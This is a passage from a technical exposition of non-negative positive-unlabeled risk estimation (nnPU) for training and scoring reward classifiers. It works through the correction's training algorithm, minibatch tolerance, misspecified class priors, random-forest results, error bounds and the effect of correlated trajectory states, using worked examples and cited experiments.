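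Setting η too high also lowers the term. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which trains a reward model with the logistic form of uPU, sets η to 0.5 throughout. If only 30% of the unlabeled states were successes, a perfect classifier would have a zero-one term of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With the logistic loss, the estimate would again have no lower bound, even with unlimited data, because each increase of 1 in the output on all successes would lower it by about 0.2.

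A negative-class term at or above zero does not prove that the classifier is sound either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ESA*, argue that keeping the risk from going negative still leaves errors near the boundary between classes. In the small example, a classifier could accept all 4 training expert states, 2 of the 4 successful rollouts and 2 of the 6 failures. Its negative-class term would be 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and its estimate would be 0, yet it would misclassify 4 of the 10 rollouts. Held-out expert states would reveal these errors if they resemble the agent's successes. The classifier would accept about half of them, and the estimate would become 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.4, its true error rate.

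## The non-negative correction and its training step

Kiryo and colleagues correct the unbiased estimator by replacing its negative-class term with zero whenever that term is negative. The result is the non-negative estimator, nnPU:

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{nnPU}}(g) = \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^+(g) + \max\left\{0,\; \widehat{R}_u^-(g) - \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^-(g)\right\}.$$

The hats mark averages over the data. The first term needs no correction because it is an average of non-negative losses on the expert set. Whenever the correction acts, the nnPU estimate is larger than the uPU estimate, so on average nnPU overestimates the risk of a fixed classifier. This bias shrinks quickly as the amount of data grows.

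### Many classifiers score zero

Under the zero-one loss, the memorising classifier has a first term of 0 and a negative-class term of −η, which the maximum turns into 0. Its nnPU estimate is therefore exactly 0. Since neither term of nnPU can be negative, 0 is a global minimum. In the small example with 4 expert states, 10 rollout states and η = 0.4:

| Classifier | uPU | nnPU | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
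| Gets every state right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects every state | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Memorises the 4 expert states | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With the logistic loss, the estimate approaches 0 without reaching it. For the earlier network that outputs a on the training expert states and −a on everything else, the nnPU estimate is 0.05 at a = 2 and 0.003 at a = 5, while the true risk rises from 0.93 to 2.01.

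These figures come from the formula, not from experiments, and the same arithmetic gives the number of ties. Any classifier that accepts all 4 expert states and at most 4 of the 10 rollouts scores 0. There are 1,024 ways to accept or reject the 10 rollouts, and 386 of them accept 4 or fewer. Their error rates on the buffer range from 0 to 0.8, with the highest rate coming from accepting 4 failures and rejecting all 4 successes.

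Under uPU, a network can lower its estimated risk by moving from the correct classifier to the memorising one. The correction still removes this advantage, because both classifiers now have the same estimated risk. The training procedure and the functions the network learns most easily determine which of the two it learns.

### The algorithm

Deep networks learn from minibatches, small random portions of the data, with one gradient step per minibatch. The algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues has two settings besides η: the tolerance β, which is zero or more, and a factor γ between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

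1. Shuffle the expert set and the rollout buffer, and divide them into N minibatches that each contain some of both.
2. On minibatch i, compute the negative-class term, $r_i = \widehat{R}_u^- - \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^-$.
3. If $r_i \geq -\beta$, take an ordinary step. This follows the gradient of the whole uPU estimate on the minibatch, with the optimiser's usual step size.
4. If $r_i < -\beta$, take a reversed step. This follows the gradient of $-r_i$ alone, with the step size multiplied by γ.
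5. After the last minibatch, reshuffle and start again.

An optimiser changes the network's weights to lower the quantity it is given, so giving it $-r_i$ raises $r_i$ and makes the network fit that minibatch less closely. The reversed step leaves out the expert term $\eta\widehat{R}_p^+$. It is as large as an ordinary step when γ = 1, and the algorithm skips the minibatch when γ = 0. Kiryo and colleagues report that the choice of γ matters little with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

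Step 3 tests the negative-class term, not the whole estimate. *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2019) instead describes the test as a check on whether the whole estimate is above zero. A program written that way would trigger the correction later, at about a = 0.87 instead of 0.64 for the memorising network above.

Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026), in *No Data Is Not No Risk*, write the two kinds of step as a single loss:

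$$L_i = \begin{cases} \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^+ + r_i & \text{if } r_i \geq -\beta, \\ -\gamma\, r_i & \text{if } r_i < -\beta. \end{cases}$$

They used it to rank companies by the risk of future misconduct reports, with 22,990 companies that had a recorded incident as positives and 274,652 others as unlabeled. They set η to 0.12, β to 0 and γ to 1. This form is convenient to program, but its value no longer estimates the risk. At β = 0, the value drops abruptly from $\eta\widehat{R}_p^+$ to 0 as $r_i$ falls through zero, then rises as $r_i$ falls further. An engineer who plots $L_i$ could mistake worsening overfitting for an ordinary increase in loss, so it is better to plot $r_i$ separately.

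### Clamping against the reversed step

A simpler method, clamping, puts the maximum directly in the loss and differentiates it automatically. When $r_i$ is negative, the clamped term is constant, so only the expert term contributes a gradient. The resulting update raises the outputs on expert states, which can lower the negative-class term further.

The small example shows the difference. Suppose a network with the logistic loss outputs +2 on the 4 expert states and −2 on the 10 rollouts, so its negative-class term is −0.72. The table gives the change in each output per unit of step size, calculated as if each output could move independently.

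| Step | Each expert state | Each rollout state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (uPU) | +0.100 | −0.012 |
| Clamped | +0.012 | 0 |
| Reversed, γ = 1 | −0.088 | +0.012 |

The ordinary step widens the gap between experts and rollouts, the clamped step widens it much more slowly, and the reversed step narrows it. From the same starting point, one ordinary step and one reversed step add up to one clamped step. But the algorithm keeps taking reversed steps for as long as minibatches fail the test, rather than alternating on a fixed schedule. Clamping, in contrast, changes the negative-class term only as a side effect of training on the expert term.

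The memorising classifier therefore minimises the nnPU formula, but the algorithm does not stay at it. Measured with the zero-one loss, the classifier's negative-class term is −η, so the algorithm takes a reversed step on every minibatch if the tolerance is below η.

These steps can be very weak if the network is already confident. With the sigmoid loss, the gradient with respect to an output is proportional to D(1−D), which is 0.235 at an output of 0.5 and 0.0066 at an output of 5. A network that has memorised its data with outputs near ±5 therefore gets a correction about 35 times weaker than one with outputs near ±0.5. An adaptive optimiser can offset part of this, but it is still safer to apply the correction from the start than to add it once a network has overfitted.

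*Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* compared the clamped and reversed versions directly. It argues that when a minibatch has a negative term, the model has already started to overfit, and clamping can stop the term from falling further but can't undo the overfitting. The experiments used labels that name a wrong class, so the estimator had one term per class. The clamped version applied a maximum to each term, and the reversed version took its step only on the terms below −β, with β = 0 and γ = 1.

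With linear models, the uncorrected, clamped and reversed versions performed about equally well on three sets of small greyscale images. With a perceptron on those sets, and with two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected version performed worst and the reversed version best for most of training. The data weren't positive-unlabeled, but the result probably carries over to positive-unlabeled learning because a subtracted loss causes the overfitting in both cases.

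*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), which allows several labelled classes, still uses plain clamping, setting each class's part of the estimate to zero when it is negative. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) calls the reversed step "defitting" and replaces it with an absolute value, which gives similar or slightly better accuracy.

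### Minibatches and the tolerance β

The nnPU formula applies the maximum once, to the whole dataset. A program that works on minibatches applies it to each one separately, and the two calculations can disagree. If one minibatch has a negative-class term of 0.2 and another has −0.2, the term for both together is 0 and the formula adds nothing to the loss. Clamping them separately gives 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. A negative minibatch can no longer offset a positive one, so the average of the clamped terms is always at least as large as the clamped average:

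$$\max\left\{0, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\right\} \leq \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{0, r_i\}.$$

Minimising the right-hand side minimises an upper bound on nnPU. Kiryo and colleagues accept this because the bound splits into minibatches that can be processed in parallel, while the exact formula needs all the data at every step. Their algorithm does not exactly minimise the bound either, because it reverses the gradient where the bound would have none.

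Random variation between minibatches makes the disagreement larger, because even a perfect classifier can have a negative term by chance. Under the zero-one loss, with η = 0.4 and 100 rollouts per minibatch, this happens whenever a minibatch contains fewer than 40 successes, which is the case for about 46% of minibatches. The upper bound gives this classifier a loss of about 0.02, or about 0.04 if the minibatches hold 25 rollouts.

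The tolerance β allows for this noise. At β = 0, every minibatch with a negative term triggers a reversed step, as 46% of minibatches do in this example. At β = 0.1, a reversed step requires fewer than 30 successes in the minibatch, which happens about 1.5% of the time. A larger tolerance also lets real overfitting go further before the algorithm reverses a step.

If β is at least η times the largest value of the loss, the algorithm never takes a reversed step and just minimises uPU. The sigmoid loss has a largest value of 1, so β = η is enough, and Kiryo and colleagues ran uPU on even and odd digits by setting β to 1/2. The logistic loss has no largest value, so no finite β turns the correction off completely, and raising β only delays the first reversed step.

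A suitable tolerance thus depends on the loss and on η. With the sigmoid loss, β = 0.1 is a quarter of the way to the floor when η is 0.4, but it reaches the floor when η is 0.1, which switches the correction off. A reward classifier trained with a fixed β from the start of an agent's learning, when successes are rare, could therefore lose the correction. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* also allows a negative β, which triggers the reversed step while the term is still slightly positive.

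### Where training settles

The two kinds of step pull the classifier in opposite directions, and one can derive where they balance. Suppose the classifier confidently accepts all expert states. Under the zero-one loss, and nearly so under the sigmoid loss, the negative-class term is then

$$r = (\text{share of rollouts called positive}) - \eta.$$

Ordinary steps reduce the share of rollouts classified as positive when it is above η, and if β = 0, reversed steps increase it when it is below η. Training therefore pushes the share towards η, which in the small example means accepting 4 of the 10 rollouts. The same is approximately true for the logistic loss when all outputs have the same large absolute value. If β is positive, the share can fall to η − β before reversed steps begin. If the classifier accepts only a fraction q of the expert states, the balance point moves from η to ηq.

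A classifier doesn't always reach this point. If some failures look just like successes, the network can't reject them without also rejecting experts, and the share stays above η.

*Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) shows training curves that fit the derivation. In one experiment, the method assumed more positives among the unlabeled examples than there were, and the negative-class term quickly fell towards zero and then oscillated around it. Because that assumption was wrong, the curves confirm how the training steps behave when the term is near zero, but they don't show that the resulting classifier is good.

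The balance determines how many rollouts the classifier accepts but not which ones. In the small example, there are 210 ways to accept 4 of 10 rollouts, and only one is correct. The reversed step can't separate the correct one from the others because it uses no information about which rollouts are successes.

nnPU still finds good classifiers, plausibly because networks tend to learn simple functions first. A feature that most expert states share, such as the memory module sitting in its slot, lets a network raise the expert outputs together, which also raises the outputs on rollouts with that feature. Memorising requires a separate adjustment for each image and usually comes later. Reversed steps would then interrupt training around when the network has learned the shared feature and is beginning to memorise. This is an interpretation, and the experiments below measured accuracy and risk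 but did not record which features the networks learned.

It also suggests when nnPU will fail. If the demonstrations share a simple feature that has nothing to do with success, such as bright lighting, the network may learn that feature first. Reversed steps will still keep the network from rejecting every rollout, but they may raise the scores of the most brightly lit rollouts instead of the successful ones. The negative-class term would look normal, so a person would have to check the accepted rollouts.

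### Four datasets

On the even and odd digits from the previous section, nnPU's training risk fell and then flattened instead of turning negative. By the end of training, nnPU had a lower test risk than both uPU and PN learning.

Kiryo and colleagues then trained larger networks on four datasets, with 1,000 labelled positives and the whole training set as unlabeled data:

- MNIST, with even digits as positives and a six-layer perceptron.
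- epsilon, a set of 400,000 examples with 2,000 features and two ready-made classes, also with a six-layer perceptron.
- 20News, 11,314 newsgroup posts divided by subject, with a five-layer perceptron that received averaged word vectors.
- CIFAR-10, with vehicles as positives, animals as negatives and a 13-layer convolutional network.

The share of positives ranged from 0.40 to 0.50. All runs used the sigmoid loss, with β = 0 and γ = 1 for nnPU, and the results are averages over 10 random samplings. uPU overfitted on all four datasets and nnPU did not. The test risk of nnPU was also lower than that of PN learning on MNIST, epsilon and CIFAR-10, and about the same on 20News.

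The comparison with uPU is more informative because both methods had the same data. PN learning had the same 1,000 positives but only about 250 to 560 labelled negatives. Kiryo and colleagues used the theory of Niu and colleagues to choose that number so that nnPU could outperform PN learning given enough unlabeled data. The result shows that nnPU can outperform PN learning on a small set of labelled failures, but it doesn't show that labelled failures are unnecessary.

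Kiryo and colleagues report these results as curves. Wilton, Koay and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with the same network designs in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization*. They added three datasets: forest cover types (Covtype), mushrooms, and network traffic with attacks as the positive class (UNSW-NB15). These are their test accuracies, averaged over five runs.

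| Dataset | uPU network | nnPU network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.0% | 93.1% |
| epsilon | 61.8% | 73.8% |
| 20News | 45.0% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 81.9% |
| Covtype | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| Mushrooms | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 76.6% | 76.6% |

Rejecting every test image would score about 51% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10, so the uPU networks learned little that carried over to new images. The correction made almost no difference on the last three datasets, which have between 39 and 112 features, compared with 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Fewer features may make it harder to single out individual examples, though Wilton and colleagues didn't test this. Reward classifiers that work from camera images are closer to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 cases.

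### When η is wrong

In these experiments η was known. To see how much that mattered, Kiryo and colleagues retrained nnPU with η set 10% or 20% too low or too high and everything else unchanged.

| Dataset | Effect on test risk |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Larger errors did more harm, and low values did more than high ones |
| epsilon | The correct value and both high values were similar, with 10% too high the best |
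| 20News | 10% too high was best, then the correct value, then 20% too high |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% too high was best, and the correct value was similar to 10% too high |

The balance point alone doesn't explain this pattern. If the true share of successes is 0.4 and the engineer enters 0.32, training pushes the classifier to accept 32% of rollouts. Even if all of those are successes, it wrongly rejects successes that make up another 8% of rollouts. If the engineer enters 0.48, at best the classifier accepts all the successes plus failures that make up 8% of rollouts. The zero-one loss counts these two errors equally.

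Kiryo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from overfitting. A higher η makes the negative-class term smaller, so the reversed step acts earlier and training moves further from uPU. This adds bias but protects more against overfitting, and with β = 0 the protection sometimes outweighed the added bias. Setting η too low delays the correction.

*Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* gives some independent support. When the method assumed too few positives among the unlabeled examples, the correctly computed negative-class term fell well below zero and the network overfitted severely within a few epochs (passes through the data). Assuming too many positives produced the milder oscillation described above.

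This asymmetry may not carry over to rewards. Test risk counts a rejected success and an accepted failure equally, but an agent doesn't encounter them equally often. It seeks out states with high reward, so a few wrongly accepted failures can dominate its behaviour. A slightly high η may therefore give a better classifier but a worse reward. The tested errors in η were also small. At the start of an agent's training, when perhaps 2% of rollouts succeed, a guess of 4% is 100% too high.

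### Decision trees and the formula without the reversed step

Wilton and colleagues also used uPU and nnPU to train random forests, which make it possible to examine the nnPU formula without gradient steps. A forest combines many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data by whether one feature exceeds a threshold, then assigns a single prediction to each leaf at the end of the splits. Wilton and colleagues chose each split to reduce the uPU or nnPU estimate as much as possible. They used 100 trees of unlimited depth, 1,000 labelled positives and the whole training set as unlabeled data.

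The table gives the training estimate followed by the test risk. Both use the zero-one loss and are averaged over five runs. The column headings show the loss used to choose the splits.

| Dataset | uPU, quadratic | uPU, logistic | nnPU, quadratic | nnPU, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.47 / 0.49 | −0.08 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.38 / 0.40 | −0.17 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.21 |
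| 20News | −0.48 / 0.56 | −0.22 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.18 |
| Mushrooms | −0.36 / 0.39 | −0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.58 / 0.65 | −0.03 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.14 |

The uPU forest with the quadratic loss on MNIST looks almost exactly like the memorising classifier. Its training estimate of −0.47 is close to the floor of −0.5, and its test risk of 0.49 is that of a classifier that rejects every image. Its F-score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of accepted images that are positive, was 0.00, so it recognised essentially no even digits in the test set.

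The way the trees grow explains both results. On MNIST each labelled image has a weight of about 0.5/1000 and each unlabeled image 1/60,000, so one labelled image weighs as much as 30 unlabeled ones. If P is the total weight of the labelled images in a leaf and U the total weight of the unlabeled ones, the leaf's uPU estimate under the quadratic loss is 4P(1 − P/U). For a leaf with one labelled image, this is 0 with 30 unlabeled images, −0.004 with 10 and −0.058 with 1. Isolating labelled images lowers the estimate, so the tree keeps splitting until each one is nearly alone in its leaf, and a new even digit lands in some other leaf.

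Under nnPU the leaf's estimate is already 0 at 30 unlabeled images and can't fall further, so the tree stops splitting there. The leaf then classifies all of its images as even, including the unlabeled ones. Like the minibatch algorithm, this procedure clamps each part separately and so minimises an upper bound on nnPU.

A tree that isolated every labelled image would also have an nnPU estimate of 0. The forests reached a training estimate of 0.00 too, but their test risk on MNIST was only 0.04, because each tree grows from large leaves to small ones and stops at the first zero. Clamping is enough for trees because a finished leaf doesn't change. In a network, the expert term keeps moving the weights after the negative-class term reaches zero, and the reversed step is meant to counteract that movement.

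## Small expert sets and large rollout buffers

Engineers can use uPU and nnPU to score a classifier or to train one. Scoring uses fresh expert states and rollouts to estimate the error of a classifier that is already fixed, whereas training also uses the data to choose the classifier. The theory gives useful guarantees for scoring but much weaker ones for training a deep network.

### Scoring a fixed classifier

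Suppose η is 0.5 and a classifier gets a quarter of the successes and a quarter of the failures wrong, so its true risk is 0.25. An engineer scores it with uPU and the zero-one loss on 50 expert states and 10,000 rollout states, all held out from training and independent of each other. If m is the classifier's miss rate on successes and w is the share of rollouts it accepts, the variance of the estimate is

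$$\frac{4\eta^2\, m(1-m)}{n_p} + \frac{w(1-w)}{n_u}.$$

Here m is 0.25 and w is 0.5. The expert states alone contribute a standard deviation of 0.061 to the estimate, and the rollouts alone contribute 0.005. Enlarging the buffer to a million states would cut the rollouts' contribution to 0.0005 but leave the total at 0.061, whereas adding 50 expert states would cut the total to 0.043.

The loss also affects the variance. Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, derive the variance of a family of unbiased estimators that includes uPU, assuming unlimited unlabeled data. For uPU, this variance is η²/n_p times the variance of ℓ(g,+1) − ℓ(g,−1) over the successes. With the logistic loss, that difference is −g, so a confident network gets a noisy score. If its outputs on successes have a standard deviation of 5 and η = 0.5,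 the score from 50 experts has a standard deviation of 0.35. The zero-one loss is therefore safer for scoring, even if training used the logistic loss.

### What clipping does to the score

nnPU gives the same score as uPU unless the negative-class term is below zero, in which case it clips the term to zero. Take a classifier that recognises 60% of successes and accepts 10% of failures, again with η = 0.5. It accepts 35% of all rollouts, and its true risk is again 0.25. Suppose the buffer is large enough to measure the 35% almost exactly, but there are only 10 held-out expert states.

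| Experts recognised | Probability | uPU | nnPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 83.3% | 0.15 or more | same as uPU |
| 8 | 12.1% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 4.0% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.6% | −0.15 | 0 |

The uPU score averages 0.25 and the nnPU score averages 0.261, so nnPU is biased upward by 0.011. nnPU is still more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.139 compared with 0.155 for uPU, because clipping raises only scores that are far too low.

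Kiryo and colleagues prove that nnPU has a lower mean squared error than uPU under four conditions:

- The negative-class term has some chance of falling below zero.
- The loss satisfies the symmetric condition.
- The weighted loss on failures, $(1-\eta)R_n^-(g)$, is at least some α > 0.
- The buffer is so much larger than the expert set that, whenever clipping occurs, the rollout average is at most 2α too low.

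To see why, let A be the expert term $\eta\widehat{R}_p^+$ and B a negative-class term below zero. uPU estimates the risk as A + B, and nnPU estimates it as A. With a symmetric loss, an expert set that happens to be too easy lowers A and B by the same amount. Under the four conditions, the true risk is then at least A + |B|, so nnPU is too low by some amount e ≥ |B|, and uPU is too low by e + |B|. uPU's squared error is therefore larger than nnPU's by 2e|B| + B², which is at least 3B².

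With a small buffer, an unlucky draw of rollouts can make B negative while A is already too high. Clipping then moves the score further from the truth. The proof doesn't cover the logistic loss.

### How often clipping happens

Kiryo and colleagues also bound the probability of clipping for a fixed classifier. If C is the largest value the loss can take,

$$\Pr(\text{negative-class term} < 0) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{2(\alpha/C)^2}{\eta^2/n_p + 1/n_u}\right).$$

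The proof concerns the probability that the term falls from its expected value to zero. That expected value is $(1-\eta)R_n^-(g)$, so α must be a lower bound on this weighted risk. The paper's lemma instead requires $R_n^-(g) \geq \alpha$, and its appendix drops the factor 1−η. Lu and colleagues keep the factor in their version for two unlabeled sets.

The factor changes the bound substantially. Suppose η is 0.5, the loss is at most 1, and there are 50 experts and a million rollouts. If the average loss on failures is 0.1, using α = 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.02, but the correct α is 0.05, which gives 0.37. With the correct α, the average loss on failures would have to be 0.2 to give a bound of 0.02.

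The bias of nnPU is at most Cη times the bound on clipping, so for a fixed α > 0 it shrinks exponentially as both samples grow. The random error shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to

$$\chi = \frac{2\eta}{\sqrt{n_p}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}}.$$

The table uses η = 0.5, C = 1 and a weighted risk of α = 0.1.

| Expert states | Rollout states | χ | Bound on clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.151 | 0.020 |
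| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.142 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.101 | 0.0003 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.354 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the buffer by 100 lowers χ by 6%, while doubling the expert set lowers it by 29%. Like uPU, nnPU is consistent. By the theorem, with 50 experts and a million rollouts, the score is within about 0.20 of the true risk for 95% of samples. This guarantee is conservative, since the standard deviation in the first example was only 0.061. But reducing the random part of the guarantee to 0.05 would take about 740 experts, even with unlimited rollouts.

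Buffer size matters more when successes are rare. The two parts of χ are equal when n_u = n_p/(4η²). With 50 experts, this means 50 rollouts at η = 0.5 but about 31,000 at η = 0.02. The estimate must also be more precise at η = 0.02, because a classifier that rejects everything has a risk of only 0.02. With 10,000 rollouts, χ is 0.016, nearly as large as that risk.

For a perfect classifier, α is 0 and the bound on clipping is 1, which gives no information. Clipping does in fact happen for about half of all buffers, but it does little harm. With a million independent rollouts and η = 0.5, the bias under the zero-one loss is about 0.0002. For any classifier, the bias is at most half the standard deviation of the negative-class term, and so at most

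$$\frac{C}{4}\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{n_p} + \frac{1}{n_u}}.$$

This is 0.018 for 50 experts and a million rollouts, and it doesn't require any assumption about α.

Lu and colleagues suggest using a corrected estimate to tune a network's settings without labelled validation data. For this use, it is better to pool the held-out experts before clipping. In the example with 10 experts, splitting 50 experts into five groups of 10 and averaging the five clipped scores would leave the bias at 0.011, while pooling all 50 and clipping once would reduce it to about 0.001.

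### From one classifier to many

One reviewer of Kiryo and colleagues' paper was surprised that training produces negative estimates, because the lemma makes them unlikely. The lemma applies only to a classifier fixed in advance, while training searches among many classifiers and favours those with low estimates. If 200 classifiers each have a 1.8% chance of a negative term and make independent mistakes, at least one will have a negative term on about 97% of datasets.

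A guarantee for training must therefore hold for every classifier the method could choose. Write ĝ for the classifier with the lowest estimated risk and g* for the one with the lowest true risk in the same class. Since ĝ's estimate is no higher than g*'s, its true risk can exceed that of g* by at most twice the largest estimation error in the class. Kiryo and colleagues compare the resulting bounds on R(ĝ) − R(g*), each of which holds with probability at least 1−δ:

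| Part of the bound | uPU | nnPU |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, experts | $8L\eta\,\mathfrak{R}_p$ | $16L\eta\,\mathfrak{R}_p$ |
| Complexity, rollouts | $4L\,\mathfrak{R}_u$ | $8L\,\mathfrak{R}_u$ |
| Random error | $2C\chi\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$ | $2C\chi\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2}$ |
| Clipping bias | none | $2C\eta\Delta$ |

L is the steepest slope of the loss. $\mathfrak{R}_p$ and $\mathfrak{R}_u$ are the Rademacher complexities of the class for samples the size of the expert set and the buffer, respectively. Δ is the bound on clipping, with the same α used for the whole class.

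The complexity terms for nnPU are twice as large as those for uPU because of how the bound is proved, so the difference doesn't show that nnPU makes larger errors. uPU is a sum over individual states, so a standard argument applies directly. The maximum in nnPU depends on all states at once, so the proof has to use a version of the complexity with an absolute value inside it, which introduces the factor of 2. The proof also assumes that the class contains −g whenever it contains g.

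If the term that nnPU clips at zero is not negative on the data for any classifier in the class, uPU and nnPU select the same classifier, but their bounds still differ. The linear model for even and odd digits gave identical results under both methods. Kiryo and colleagues attribute the different constants in the bounds mainly to the proofs.

### The assumptions behind the training bounds

The nnPU bound requires every classifier in the class to have a weighted loss of at least α on failures. Under the zero-one loss, a class violates this condition if it contains a classifier that rejects everything, because that classifier makes no mistakes on failures. The condition also excludes a perfect classifier, which is the goal of training.

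With the sigmoid loss and outputs limited to between −5 and 5, the loss on a failure can't fall below 0.0067. At η = 0.5, this guarantees only α = 0.0033. With 50 experts and a million rollouts, the upper bound on the probability of clipping is 0.996, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 53,000 experts. The condition therefore holds formally, but the bound is almost uninformative for an expert set of realistic size.

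The limit on the bias from the previous section is the same for every classifier, so we can fix this weakness by using that limit in place of CηΔ in the proof. The clipping part of the bound then shrinks at the same rate as the random error rather than exponentially, and the result does not need α.

The complexity terms are a more serious obstacle. For a linear model with bounded weights, they shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Lu and colleagues prove the same rate for deep networks, but with a factor that multiplies together the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices. For a network with six weight matrices of norm 2, inputs of length at most 1 and the sigmoid loss, the complexity part of their bound is about 71 with 50 experts, a million rollouts and η = 0.5. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless here. Weight matrices in real networks often have much larger norms.

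Some limit on complexity is necessary. The perfect classifier and the memorising one both have an nnPU estimate of 0, so no theorem about the minimiser alone could guarantee that minimising the estimate selects the better one.

Lu and colleagues' experiments with two unlabeled sets show how the benefit of correcting the risk estimator depends on model complexity. The corrected estimator clips each class's part of the risk at zero. The researchers trained linear and deep models with the logistic loss for 200 passes through the data. The table gives final test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

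| Dataset and shares of positives in the two sets | Linear, unbiased | Deep, unbiased | Deep, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% and 20% | 89.8% | 78.0% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, 60% and 40% | 87.2% | 53.3% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% and 20% | 80.5% | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% and 40% | 76.3% | 57.3% | 76.8% |

The deep networks did worse than the linear models in all four cases without the correction. The corrected networks did better than the linear models, but by less than one point in the two harder cases. A linear model, which doesn't need the correction, may therefore be almost as good as a corrected network when the sets are nearly alike.

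### How many labelled failures the buffer is worth

An engineer could also pay someone to label failures and use PN learning. Niu and colleagues compare the error bounds for the two approaches. Apart from a common factor, the bounds are

$$\text{PN: } \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n_p}} + \frac{1-\eta}{\sqrt{n_n}}, \qquad \text{uPU: } \frac{2\eta}{\sqrt{n_p}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}},$$

where n_n is the number of labelled failures. The expert term is twice as large for uPU because the experts help to estimate the loss on both classes. Subtracting η/√n_p from each shows that the uPU bound is tighter when

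$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n_p}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-\eta}{\sqrt{n_n}}.$$

Niu and colleagues tested this on points drawn from two overlapping two-dimensional Gaussians, with 45 labelled positives, 5 labelled negatives and η = 0.5. The right side is 0.224 and the expert term is 0.075, so the uPU bound is tighter once there are more than 45 unlabeled points. They trained linear classifiers on 100 random samples for each buffer size from 5 to 200 and measured the error on a million test points. The error curves crossed very close to the size the theory predicted. The results also agreed closely with the theory on nine benchmark datasets, with 25 positives and 5 negatives.

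For an expert set of 50, the condition gives the number of labelled failures at which the PN bound catches up:

| Share of successes (η) | Buffer of 10,000 | Unlimited buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,390 | 4,050 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 272 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 |

Unlabeled rollouts help most when successes are rare, because most of the buffer is then failures. When 80% of rollouts succeed, PN learning with 4 labelled failures has a tighter error bound than PU learning, however large the buffer grows. The comparison assumes a symmetric loss, a function class of limited complexity, a known η and independent samples. It also compares upper bounds, so it is a rough guide to the actual errors.

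Sakai and colleagues combine the two kinds of data by averaging the PN estimate with one that uses the unlabeled data. Hirose and colleagues measured how much this reduces the variance of the estimate for a fixed classifier, using 30 labeled examples of each class. With equally common classes and the logistic loss, 1,000 unlabeled examples reduced the variance by only 5%, or by 12% with their more general combination.

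They also trained networks with the non-negative correction, using 15 labelled images of one class, 45 of the other and 5,000 unlabeled ones. Sakai and colleagues' combination raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.8% at telling handwritten fours from nines. At telling photographs of cats from dogs, it raised accuracy only from 54.3% to 55.0%, well within the variation between runs.

### States from one trajectory

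The sample sizes in all the calculations above are counts of independent states. Kiryo and colleagues assume independent draws within the expert set and within the buffer, but consecutive states in a trajectory are nearly identical. Recording ten times as many frames per second produces ten times as many expert states but almost no new information.

If every trajectory has k states and the losses on two states from the same trajectory have an average correlation of ρ, then n states estimate the average loss about as precisely as n/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent states. Suppose an expert set holds 50 demonstrations of 100 states each, and η is 0.5.

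| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent states | Expert part of χ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 459 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.14 |

When ρ is unknown, the safe choice is to set n_p to the number of demonstrations. The theorems for a fixed classifier then still hold, provided the demonstrations are independent and equally long, because replacing one of the 50 demonstrations changes the expert average by at most C/50. Counting states instead makes the guarantees look much stronger than they are. For α = 0.1 and a million independent rollouts, the bound on the probability of clipping is 0.018 if n_p counts the 50 demonstrations, but about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ if it counts their 5,000 states.

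The buffer's effective sample size shrinks in the same way. If its million states come from 1,000 episodes, the rollout part of χ could be as high as 0.032 instead of 0.001. Episodes aren't fully independent either, because the agent learns from earlier ones.

Correlation between samples doesn't bias uPU for a fixed classifier, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are correlated. But it makes the estimate noisier, so nnPU clips more often and becomes more biased.

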